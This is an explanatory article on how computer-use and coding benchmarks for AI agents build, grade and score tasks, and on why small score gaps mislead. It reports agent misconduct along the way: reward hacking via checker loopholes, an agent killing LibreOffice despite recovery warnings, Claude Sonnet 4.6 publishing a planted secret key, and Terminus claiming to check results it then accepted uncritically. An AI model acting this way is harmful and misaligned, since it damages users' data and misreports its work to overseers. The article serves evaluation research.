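# Evaluating AI agents on computer-use tasks and reading small differences in benchmark scores

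## What is a computer-use benchmark, and what does its score report?

A computer-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well an AI system operates a computer. In each task, the system gets a working machine, usually a simulated one, and an instruction a person might give an assistant: delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, rename a sheet in a workbook, or fill in the addresses on a reminder email. Once the system stops, a program inspects the machine to check whether the result is right. The score is the share of tasks that pass. AI developers publish it alongside scores for coding and web research when they release a new model.

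A computer-use benchmark tests a computer-use agent, meaning an AI model together with the software around it, which views the screen or some other description of the machine and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands. The agent does much of its work through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that a person sees and clicks. Some earlier tests offered only recorded demonstrations, with no live machine. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes such datasets for assuming that each task has a single solution. Its benchmark gives agents a real operating system and grades the outcome.

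### One task from instruction to grade

In its review of OSWorld, the research group Epoch AI shows a task whose whole instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

Before the agent receives that sentence, the benchmark's software starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The software can return it to a saved snapshot after every attempt, so nothing the agent breaks carries over to the next task. For this task, the virtual machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. Each task has a setup file that lists what to download and which programs to open. Xie and colleagues wanted many tasks to begin partway through a job, since that is often when people ask for help. The benchmark's 369 tasks have 302 different starting states.

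The agent then gets its first observation, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on the screen, with their labels, positions and sizes. With a screenshot, the model has to work out the exact pixel to click. A tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and some programs support accessibility trees poorly.

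The model outputs an action, which in OSWorld is a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. For the slides, an agent might click the second-to-last thumbnail, hold Shift, click the last one, and then copy and paste. Each action changes the machine and produces a new observation, which the model uses to choose its next action. The agent can also output WAIT, DONE to declare the task finished, or FAIL to declare it impossible. FAIL is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks, which require something the software cannot do.

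The step budget is the largest number of actions or turns an agent may take on one task. An agent that never declares itself finished runs until it reaches this limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15. The trajectory is the full record of an attempt's observations, reasoning, actions and results.

The last part is the checker, the program that decides whether the agent did the task. In a bookkeeping task that Xie and colleagues describe, the checker brings the spreadsheet to the front, copies the file out of the virtual machine and compares certain cells with a reference copy. For the slide task, the finished presentation must contain the right duplicates. Only the final state of the machine counts. As Epoch AI notes, a model isn't penalized for reaching that state through an unexpected series of actions, so an agent that changed the file with a script and hardly touched the Impress window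 could also pass.

Xie and colleagues describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. The agent receives an observation *o* that shows only part of the machine's state *s* (it does not show a file behind another window, for example), then chooses an action *a*. A transition function turns *s* and *a* into the next state. When the attempt ends, a reward function compares what happened with the goal and returns 1 for success, including a correct FAIL on an impossible task, or 0 for failure. The definition also allows a fraction between 0 and 1 for a goal that the agent partly achieved.

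### From single grades to a percentage

One pass of an agent through all the tasks of a benchmark is a run. If a run covers *N* tasks and the checker gives task *i* the grade *r*ᵢ, the reported figure is

success rate = 100 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

Where every grade is 0 or 1, the score is the share of tasks the agent fully completed. For OSWorld, *N* is usually 361, because eight of the 369 tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. On XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site, the benchmark's developers officially allow evaluators to leave these tasks out.

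One task is therefore worth 100/361, or 0.28 percentage points. A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. A rise from 83% to 86% is three percentage points, but a relative increase of 3.6%. On OSWorld, those three points are about eleven tasks.

The score doesn't measure time, cost or how an agent fails. An agent that duplicates the slides in four actions gets the same grade as one that takes ninety. The tasks are also small. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the minimum number of clicks, text entries and key commands was under ten for most tasks, with a median of six. The people Xie and colleagues tested took a median of 112 seconds per task. A high score therefore means that an agent finishes many short jobs, most of them part of some larger activity.

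### What the score belongs to

The score that headlines attach to a model also depends on the harness, the software a model needs to attempt the tasks. The harness shows the model the computer, passes on its actions, and sets its tools and limits. Some authors call it a scaffold. The harness already affected scores in the 2024 experiments. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it was also given the accessibility tree.

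The effect has persisted as models have improved. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results as of August 7, 2026, includes several entries that use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with a budget of 100 steps. The model averaged 66.0% over five runs in a harness called Agent S3 and scored 76.3% in another, VLAA-GUI. This gap of about 10 points is larger than the gaps between many neighboring models on the list.

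The third ingredient is the task set. In July 2025 XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a revision of OSWorld that corrected errors users had reported. According to Epoch AI, the update changed most of the task instructions and checkers, and the team has since changed about a tenth of the instructions again. Scores from before and after July 2025 therefore come from related but different tests, and even two recent scores may not come from exactly the same tasks.

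Anthropic reports a score of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, which R&D World (2026) reprinted in June, while the official results list 86.0%. Both numbers may be correct, because they come from separate evaluations. "Fable 5 scores 85%" is shorthand for the score of the model when run with a particular harness on a particular version of the tasks.

### The main families of benchmarks

OSWorld covers the desktop. Other benchmarks confine the agent to a browser, to a company's internal software or to a phone.

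| Family | Benchmarks | What the agent operates |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | OSWorld, Windows Agent Arena | A whole operating system with ordinary applications |
| Web | WebArena, VisualWebArena | Copies of websites that the testers host themselves |
| Business software | WorkArena | A commercial platform for office workflows |
| Open web | AssistantBench, WebVoyager | Live public websites |
| Mobile | AndroidWorld | An Android phone, usually emulated |

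*Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which adapts OSWorld's framework to Windows, credits OSWorld and AndroidWorld as the first benchmarks to use a real computer and a real mobile operating system. The web benchmarks have more tasks than OSWorld. Xie and colleagues list 812 for WebArena, 910 for VisualWebArena and about 23,000 for WorkArena. But many of these tasks are variants of a common template with different details. WebArena's tasks come from 241 templates and WorkArena's from only 29, so a task count can overstate how many different things a benchmark tests.

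Live websites add a further complication because nobody can freeze them. In the experiments of *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), the testers skipped a task from one web benchmark whenever its site was unreachable that day, so the number of tasks in the denominator could change from one evaluation to the next. OSWorld is also partly affected, since about 10% of its tasks rely on live internet data by Epoch AI's count.

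Difficulty also varies between benchmark families. Xie and colleagues tested people on a sample of 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions as their own benchmark, OSWorld. People completed 88% of the WebArena tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds, and 72.36% of the OSWorld tasks. A score of 75% would be below the human result on WebArena but above it on OSWorld, so a percentage means little without the name of its benchmark.

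### From 12% to 90%

When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the benchmark's tasks. It worked from the accessibility tree as text, without screenshots. Among models that worked from plain screenshots, as a person would, the best completed 5.80%.

The official results since the July 2025 revision cover plain models and agent systems. Plain models get no accessibility tree and no separate channel for running code. Agent systems, which XLANG Lab calls agentic frameworks, use one or more models in a structured workflow, often with one model planning and another finding the right place to click. Both are agents in the sense used above, but they differ in how much engineering surrounds the model.

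At the relaunch in July 2025, the best plain model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. By the end of October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62.9%, and an agent system with GPT-5 had scored 69.9% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. In December, a similar system scored 72.6% and became the first on the list to pass the human score. Plain models first passed it in April 2026. In the table that Yutori copied in August, Claude Fable 5 leads the plain models at 86.0%, and an agent system from the company Intelligence Indeed leads overall at 90.2%.

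Part of this rise did not come from better models. The step budget went from 15 in the first experiments to 100 for the recent leaders, and the 2025 revision repaired tasks that had been impossible or harder than intended. The human score comes from the original tasks and from students who had not used the software before, so a score of 80% on the revised tasks does not show that an agent beats a practiced office worker. Still, the larger step budget and the repaired tasks could not account for most of the rise from 12% to 86%. After the revision, scores went from 43.9% to 86.0% in about a year on largely the same tasks. Epoch AI, whose review criticizes the benchmark in many respects, accepted that much of the progress up to almost 70% reflected a real improvement in computer use.

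The August table predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Attention is also shifting to OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI describes as a separate and harder benchmark of 108 long tasks. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on it for GPT-6 Astra, which is not meaningfully comparable to an 86.0% on the older test.

### The leaders draw together

The top scores on OSWorld-Verified are now close enough that comparing them requires statistics, which a fifty-point gap would not. In developer-reported figures from June 2026, collected by R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 85.4%, Fable 5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. The first two differ by 0.4 points, or between one and two tasks out of 361.

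The official results look much the same. Among the plain models, Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks. Below them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Holo3, a smaller model trained specially for computer use, by 0.3 points, or one task. Three of these four entries come from one run each. The evidence here that Fable 5 operates a computer better than Opus 5 is its nine-task lead, and a few faulty checkers, a lucky run or a more helpful harness could each account for part of that lead.

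## How are the tasks built and graded?

Each grade behind Fable 5's nine-task lead came from a checker set up for that task. Xie and colleagues call this execution-based evaluation. Nine of them, all computer science students, spent about 1,800 hours building OSWorld's tasks. For each task, they spent about two hours designing the checker and about one hour on the starting state.

### From the setup file to the grade

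The setup file of an OSWorld task also contains the instruction and describes how to grade the result. The setup downloads files and opens programs, and it may run a few extra commands, such as turning an open presentation to page five.

These commands can spoil a task before the agent starts. One task has the instruction "Copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to where my cursor is located." Its setup must wait for LibreOffice Writer to finish loading, then press the down arrow eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the developers' account of their July 2025 revision, reports that the older software did not guarantee this order, so the setup of several tasks failed.

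After the agent stops, grading takes up to four steps:

1. The software prepares the machine for inspection, for example by bringing a window to the front or saving an open file.
2. A function known as a getter fetches the evidence, such as a spreadsheet or the browser's cookies.
3. For many tasks, another getter fetches a reference, such as a copy of the spreadsheet that an annotator filled in correctly.
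4. A metric function compares the evidence with the reference or with a rule, and returns the grade.

The grade is *r* = *m*(*g*(*s*), *e*, *q*), where *s* is the final state of the machine, *g* is the getter, *e* is the expected result, *q* is a set of options and *m* is the metric function. The options can matter as much as the expected result. In the bookkeeping task from the previous section, they specify which cells to compare and how strictly.

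OSWorld has 134 different evaluation functions for its 369 tasks. Xie and colleagues count five in WebArena. OSWorld is a desktop benchmark, and it needs so many because each application stores its state in a different place.

| Application | What OSWorld's checkers read |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The saved file, either against a reference copy or for one property, such as page style |
| Thunderbird (email) | Settings and data in the user's profile folder, or the accessibility tree for an unsent draft |
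| VLC (media player) | The configuration file, the saved media, the accessibility tree or the player's own web interface |
| Chrome | The running browser, through an automation library, and sometimes a page's source code |
| VS Code (code editor) | The edited files, the settings file, or internal information from an added extension |
| GIMP (image editor) | The finished image or the program's configuration files |

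### Deleting Amazon's cookies

One of the simplest checkers is for a task in which the user wants to delete any cookies that Amazon has saved. (Cookies are small files that websites use to recognize a visitor.) After the agent finishes, the getter `get_cookie_data` extracts the cookies from Chrome. The task's rule has the type "domains" and a list with one entry, ".amazon.com." The metric function `is_cookie_deleted` checks the cookies against the rule and gives credit if none from that domain remain.

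An agent passes whether it deletes Amazon's cookies through Chrome's settings menus or with a command. But the simplified script that Xie and colleagues print checks only for Amazon's cookies, so an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, logging the user out of every other site, would also pass.

The reminder email task uses a different kind of evidence. The user has drafted a message to people who haven't paid tuition and wants their addresses in the "To" field. Because the draft is unsent and open in a window, the checker reads the accessibility tree and looks for the right addresses in the recipient box. If an agent filled in the addresses correctly and then closed the draft, the checker wouldn't find them.

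A checker can also be too strict. XLANG Lab gives the example of an instruction to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. An empty line separates the paragraphs, and a person could reasonably change its spacing or leave it alone, but the reference file had only one of these versions. Another task asks the agent to join two data files without saying whether to keep the second file's header row, so several results are reasonable.

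In most such cases, the 2025 revision made the comparison less strict. Some checkers now accept any of several reference answers. Others ignore dollar signs in a currency column, accept a range of shades where the user asked for "red," or ignore tiny differences between images. One function for comparing text documents now returns a fraction between 0 and 1, so a few OSWorld tasks can give partial credit. XLANG Lab says it preferred to repair checkers and rewrote instructions only where it had to, to keep old and new scores comparable. However, Epoch AI found that most of the instructions had changed.

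### Tasks that should end in FAIL

Thirty of the tasks (8.1%) are impossible, and the right answer to them is FAIL. Xie and colleagues found them in real requests for help, where users asked about features that the software had dropped or never had. Ten of the 26 GIMP tasks are impossible. The grade on these tasks depends only on whether the agent declares FAIL, not on the state of the machine.

These tasks catch agents that report success regardless of what happens, but they also reward giving up. An agent that output FAIL at the start of every task would score 8.1%, higher than any model in the 2024 experiments scored from plain screenshots. To discourage this, the original prompt included an instruction not to "easily say" FAIL.

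It is difficult to prove that a computer task is impossible. Annotators marked changing VS Code's background as impossible because the built-in settings did not offer it, but agents did it with an extension. Other agents completed tasks marked impossible by switching to a second application. XLANG Lab responded by adding phrases such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions. The tasks now test whether an agent follows a stated restriction as well as whether it recognizes that a task is impossible.

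### Answers, addresses and records

Web benchmarks grade different evidence, partly because many of their tasks end in an answer to a question. WebArena runs on self-hosted copies of an online shop, the shop's administration system, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides the tasks into finding information, reaching a certain page, and changing content or settings. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that reuses WebArena's grading method, lists the method's three checks: `string_match` for answers, `url_match` for addresses and `program_html` for the state of a page.

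The answer check has three settings. An exact match requires the agent's text to be identical to the reference, which suits dates and numbers. The "must include" setting requires only that the reference text appear somewhere in the answer. In the fuzzy setting, a language model judges whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues use it for tasks such as comparing the walking and driving times between two places, where "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" should both count as correct. They used a version of GPT-4 as the judge and *WebChoreArena* used GPT-4o, so two benchmarks with the same protocol can have different graders.

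An answer check evaluates only the text the agent returns, so it cannot distinguish an answer found in the customer's order history from a lucky guess. A "must include" check also accepts a response that contains the right name next to three wrong ones.

The address check compares the URL of the agent's last page with the expected one. This is enough for a task such as showing the best-rated chair, which only requires reaching the right page, but it works only if the agent uses a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent named Baya that can get information through a site's API without opening the page that displays it. The check does not apply to Baya because its final URL doesn't show whether it found the right information.

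For tasks that change something, WebArena's programs check the website itself by extracting particular elements from a page, or querying the underlying data, and comparing them with what the task should have produced. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the data matter because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Checking a shop's records for an order is more reliable than checking for a confirmation page. WebArena's definition also allows a program to examine the agent's intermediate states, while OSWorld's checkers normally inspect the machine only at the end.

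A revision, WebArena Verified, replaces these checks. It grades answers with a new evaluator and many other tasks from network traffic, the record of requests and replies between browser and site. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that, in a side-by-side comparison, the old checks had wrongly passed some tasks in which the agent made formatting errors or invented information, and the full traffic record exposed them. The traffic shows what the browser requested, which neither the answer nor the last address can show. But this method also requires a browser, and the tests of Baya kept WebArena's original outcome checks for answers and page states.

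WorkArena grades on the most direct evidence. Its tasks run on ServiceNow, where companies manage things like support requests and equipment orders. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checkers look up the records and fields that the task concerns. A field either has the required value or does not, however the agent entered it, so harmless differences in wording or layout rarely affect the grade. The limitation is the same as with Amazon's cookies, in that the grade does not change if the agent also altered a record that the checker never looks up.

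AssistantBench runs agents on the live web and compares their final answer with a reference. The websites belong to third parties, so there is no database to inspect. When an answer doesn't match, the checker cannot distinguish bad reasoning from a blocked site or an outdated reference. In an audit of all these benchmarks, Dong and colleagues judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts to be wrong, and the kind of error varied with the kind of checker.

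### How OSWorld 2.0 builds a workflow

Comparing cells or cookies works well for a two-minute task with one outcome. Office work usually has many outcomes that depend on one another, and OSWorld 2.0 tries to grade this kind of work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the tasks in the original OSWorld. Two annotators timed each task and each gave a range, such as two to five hours, so the median is an estimate and less exact than the original's stopwatch times.

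About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned a field from tutorials and manuals, tried out its software, and drafted tasks from online discussions and their own work. The team also tried interviews with professionals, which gave good ideas but took too long, and questionnaires, which yielded few usable tasks. A language model could propose tasks quickly, but its proposals tended to string together unrelated operations and rely on unrealistic files. They also often overlooked other valid solutions, which a checker could have graded incorrectly.

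In one finished task, the agent must file an expense claim for an academic who gave a talk at a conference. The receipts are in an email inbox and the charges are in a bank account. A policy document lists the account code for each type of expense. The form also requires an employee number, which appears neither in the instruction nor in any email, so the agent has to copy it from an earlier claim. One recorded attempt took 493 steps across five applications.

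The bank, the inbox and the expense system are all imitations. OSWorld 2.0 has 31 self-hosted websites, including MailHub in place of Gmail and TeamChat in place of Slack. Yuan and colleagues renamed them so that an agent that closed a tab would not open the real Gmail by mistake. Each site stores its contents in a structured file. The task's author edits this file to create the starting state, and the checker reads the final version along with anything the agent uploaded. Self-hosting avoids a problem in the first OSWorld, where live sites changed their layout, blocked automated visitors or ran out of dates to book, and XLANG Lab had to replace one ticket seller with another as a result. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 can still search the open web, but the information that the tasks depend on stays fixed.

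Although the starting conditions are fixed, new information arrives while the agent is working in ten of the 108 workflows. In one, an accountant's assistant has to fill in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. Partway through, the manager grants an exception for a camera. A later message raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once will submit an incorrect form, even if it makes no other mistakes.

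Other tasks lack information that only the user has. For these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the user and answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts about the task. For example, in a visa application, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the program costs $18,000, so a careful agent asks for a better certificate before submitting. Human annotators reviewed the simulated user's replies in 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable, which suggests that agents seldom fail because of a nonsensical answer.

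### Checkpoints and model judges

OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, so an agent can earn partial credit. A single pass-or-fail grade would give the same zero to an agent that never opened the expense system and to one that forgot an attachment. The checker tests the final state against all the checkpoints at once, so the order of the work doesn't matter. In an expense report, for example, the agent can enter the hotel before or after the flights.

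Code decides most checkpoints by looking up a value in a file or in a website's stored state. A language model judges questions that a lookup can't easily settle, such as whether an edited picture looks as the user wanted or whether an email suits its recipient. Its verdicts account for 11.53% of the total score, and for no more than half of the score in any single task. The model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions rather than giving a mark out of ten, and the developers accepted each judging prompt only after it had consistently separated correct results from plausible wrong ones.

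According to Anthropic, grading by code is cheap, fast and repeatable, but it fails on valid variations that nobody expected. Anthropic says a model can handle open-ended work, but its verdicts can vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human judgment. Yuan and colleagues did this calibration with 60 intermediate states from 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human graders on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints. Three other settings, which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 93.0% to 94.9%, and some of them were stricter than the human graders. Judgments of text were generally more reliable than judgments of images.

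These are good figures for a component that controls about a ninth of the score. But Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the agents tested, and several of the others came from the same developer. The published validation does not report agreement rates separately for each agent, so it cannot show whether the judge grades all agents by the same standard.

### Three stages of checking

Long tasks leave more room for grading mistakes, and capable agents find those mistakes, so every OSWorld 2.0 task goes through three stages of quality control.

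First, a coding agent writes tests that run the scoring code on the expected ways of solving the task, to check that it gives the right credit. Then two people independently complete the whole task and check that the instruction and files contain enough to solve it, that the checkpoints cover the main work, and that the weights are balanced. Finally, several leading AI agents attempt the task, and the developers read the trajectories for solutions that the task's author hadn't thought of. If there is a disagreement at any stage, the task goes back for revision. The team removed tasks that stayed ambiguous or impossible.

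The reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent earns the grade without doing what the user asked. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker examines only the stops along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. The reviewers also look for false negatives, where the checker rejects an acceptable result, perhaps over a harmless difference in format. When a task had a limited range of good answers, the developers loosened the check to accept them. Otherwise, they tightened the instruction or dropped the task.

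For the original OSWorld, two authors who had not written a task attempted it, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of corrections. Outside users still reported about 300 problems in the next 15 months. The new procedure adds attempts by strong agents, which are good at exposing loopholes, but these attempts can reveal only the loopholes that agents in mid-2026 could find. Yuan and colleagues plan for later repairs by giving each release a fixed version of the tasks, websites and code, and they advise against comparing scores from different releases.

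### Ninety percent of the work and nothing finished

OSWorld 2.0 reports two figures for each agent. Suppose that task *i* has checkpoints with weights *w*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and that *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent satisfied checkpoint *j* and 0 if it did not. The score for the task is

*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ.

The benchmark's partial score is the average of the task scores *s*ᵢ, times 100. Binary completion, or the success rate, is the percentage of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1, meaning that every checkpoint passed. Epoch AI charts the success rate.

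The difference is easiest to see with numbers. The weights below are invented, for a simplified version of the expense claim.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Satisfied? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee number and cost center are correct | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 |
| Conference fee has the right amount and code | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 |
| Both flights have the right amounts and codes | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Both hotel stays have the right amounts and codes | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 |
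| All receipts are attached | 0.10 | No | 0.00 |
| The claim is with the right approver | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.90** |

The agent's partial score on this task is 90%, and its binary grade is 0. If it fell short in the same way on all 108 tasks, its overall partial score would be 90% and its success rate 0%. An agent that completed 54 tasks perfectly and satisfied no checkpoints in the rest would score 50% on both measures, so the first agent would rank higher on partial score but lower on success rate.

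Partial scoring rewards progress, so it can separate two agents that both finish almost nothing and show developers how far an agent got. But that progress may be of little use to users. An accounts department will probably return a claim without receipts, so an agent that completes 90% of the claim does not get the user 90% of the money. The score also depends on the weights chosen by the task's author. If the receipts had a weight of 0.40, the same work would have earned a much lower score.

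Binary completion gives credit only for work that needs no further attention, which is what someone who delegates a task usually wants. It also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all 27 is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. At 97% per checkpoint, the chance is about 44%, so a two-point gain in partial score becomes a 19-point gain in binary completion. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one misread receipt can make several fail, but the example shows why completion rates can be low when partial scores are fairly high. The best agent in Yuan and colleagues' own tests had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

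The same arithmetic applies to grading errors. If one of a task's 27 checkpoints is faulty, an otherwise perfect agent loses only a few points of partial credit on that task but fails the whole task in the binary count.

The two measures, task completion and partial score, can also rank real agents differently. On the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completes more tasks at "high" effort than at the more expensive "xhigh" effort, but its partial score is lower at "high". A claim that one agent is three points better on OSWorld 2.0 is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

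### What the final state leaves out

Both measures use the state of the machine after the agent stops. Any route to that state counts, so the grade gives almost no information about how the agent reached it.

One OSWorld 2.0 task asks for a hotel booking on a site where an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. The developers meant it to test whether an agent can click a moving target. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 had trouble with the advertisement, so it read the site's source code, found a hidden command that opens the checkout page, and used it. It received full marks. The grade is defensible as a measure of the outcome, because the user would have seen the right room at checkout, but it doesn't show whether the model can click a moving target. In another task, the same model passed a browser game by writing a script that read the picture and pressed the keys.

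In 216 trajectories of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Yuan and colleagues found that the agent had bypassed the visible interface in about a third. These bypasses ranged from calling hidden commands to forcing a frozen application to close. Some are what an experienced user would do, but others put the user's work at risk, as when an agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

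The final state can also contain damage that no checkpoint covers. One task asks the agent to complete a machine-learning project and publish the code on GitLab, a site for sharing software. The developers had planted a fake password-like key in one of the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 displayed the file and used it to work out how the program ran. It then published the file with the key inside and still scored 1.0 on the task.

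The developers caught the leak because they run eight further checks for harmful side effects on some OSWorld 2.0 tasks. These look for exposed keys, damaged documents, a full disk or loosened security settings. The developers report the results separately, and failing a check lowers neither the partial score nor the success rate.

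## How do computer-use tests differ from text-only coding tests?

OSWorld's checkers accept any method that reaches the right final state, so an agent can pass some desktop tasks mainly by writing code. Developers also publish scores on widely used tests of coding itself, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the agent works by reading and writing text.

### A repository, an issue and hidden tests

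Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's repository (its complete folder of code) from before the fix and the issue (a user's description of the problem). The agent then edits the code, and its edits are saved as a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design with 2,294 tasks. The grading software applies the agent's patch to the code and runs unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of these tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the original fix, so a failure means the agent has broken something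 else. The patch must pass both sets, which the agent doesn't see.

In one coding task, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue includes the error message, which shows that the code uses a variable named `kern` before assigning it a value. The hidden test calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks that it returns the right fraction. An agent can run the same call itself, see the error, edit the function and try again.

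OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the original tasks and dropped those with unclear issues or unfair tests, although some faulty tasks remain. Most of the tasks it kept are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers expected 39% of the fixes to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take less than an hour. The quickest fixes changed an average of five lines.

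### A container and a command line

Terminal-Bench grew out of SWE-bench. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, the developers recall asking why tasks had to be GitHub issues. They replaced the issue with a general instruction and the repository with a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a small Linux machine.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each task consists of an instruction, a container, a test script and a reference solution, according to Inspect Evals' documentation for a public version of the benchmark. The agent passes a task only if every test succeeds.

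The Terminal-Bench developers also supply a simple agent called Terminus. According to their first announcement, Terminus gives the model a single tool, a terminal session. The model sends keystrokes to the session and reads the text that appears. One early task was to encrypt data with an unfamiliar program by consulting its manual, and another was to build the Linux kernel from source code.

Terminal-Bench has since become harder. Version 3.0, released in 2026, had 74 tasks, and the best agents passed about 34% of them. Version 4.0, released that August, removed eight of those tasks, repaired 19 and had a time limit of eight hours per task.

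### The three designs side by side

| | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent perceives | Screenshots, an accessibility tree, or both | The issue, the files it opens and the output of its commands | Text in a terminal |
| How it acts | Mouse and keyboard actions, written as Python code | Commands and file edits | Keystrokes or commands |
| What state persists | The whole desktop, including open windows, unsaved work and the cursor's position | Mainly the files in the repository | Files, installed software and running programs |
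| What the checker inspects | Usually a file, a setting or an open window | How the patched code behaves when the tests run it | Whatever the test script examines, such as output files |
| What can change from outside | Live websites | Very little, because the code and its environment are fixed | Websites and downloads, in tasks that use the internet |

Computer-use tests keep their state between actions, so one mistake can affect the next action. A desktop agent that opens the wrong dialog box has to close it before it can do anything else. SWE-bench Verified grades only the agent's patch, so a crashed program or a leftover scratch file usually doesn't affect the score. Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies the agent's output files into a separate container for grading, partly to prevent cheating.

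Text-only tests can also depend on the outside world. Merrill and Shaw (2025) describe an early Terminal-Bench task that asked the agent to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defenses against automated visitors, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Some test scripts also download software during grading. Inspect Evals found that a brief network failure could produce a failing grade, and its version retries grading up to three times.

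### What pixels add

A coding agent can refer to a file by its path and a function by its name, while an agent working from screenshots has to find the right pixel. Inaccurate clicks were the most common source of error in 2024. Xie and colleagues found them in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts they examined, often after the model had written a sensible plan. They also took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well and moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen with other programs. The success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%. Coding agents have no close equivalent to this problem, because moving a window doesn't change a file's path or a function's name.

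Models have become much better at clicking since then. *OSWORLD 2.0*, whose tests date from mid-2026, attributes most failures to problems such as forgotten constraints and missing checks rather than to basic control of the interface.

Timing is still difficult because the agent sees a series of still pictures, and the screen can change while the model decides what to do. OSWorld 2.0 inserts a three-second pause after every action, which gives slow windows time to respond but doesn't help with something that keeps moving. In the hotel-booking task with the drifting advertisement, agents found the close button in the screenshot, but it had moved by the time they clicked. Only six of the 108 tasks have continuous movement like this, but waiting made up 13.9% of all the actions analyzed. A terminal usually prints a new prompt when a command finishes, so the agent has a clearer signal that it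 can continue.

A misplaced click also rarely produces an error message, because clicking the wrong menu is still a valid action. The agent has to notice the mistake in the next screenshot. Xie and colleagues saw Claude 3 Opus mistake column B of a spreadsheet for column C. In the `kernS` task, by contrast, Python stops with an error message that includes the name of the variable that caused the problem.

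Mistakes can still go unreported in text-only tests, because software can flag a malformed command but generally can't detect that the agent has asked for the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent Terminus had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum, but the data file used a different unit from the usual one. The fitting program ran without an error message and returned impossible values, including negative peak heights. Terminus said it was checking the results and accepted them anyway.

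These difficulties weaken the link between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for an agent. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up almost without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots may never manage it. The research group METR found a strong link between the two in software engineering. In OSWorld 2.0, however, of the tasks that would take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 70%) and 44.4% were hard (below 30%), though these cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary.

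### What code adds

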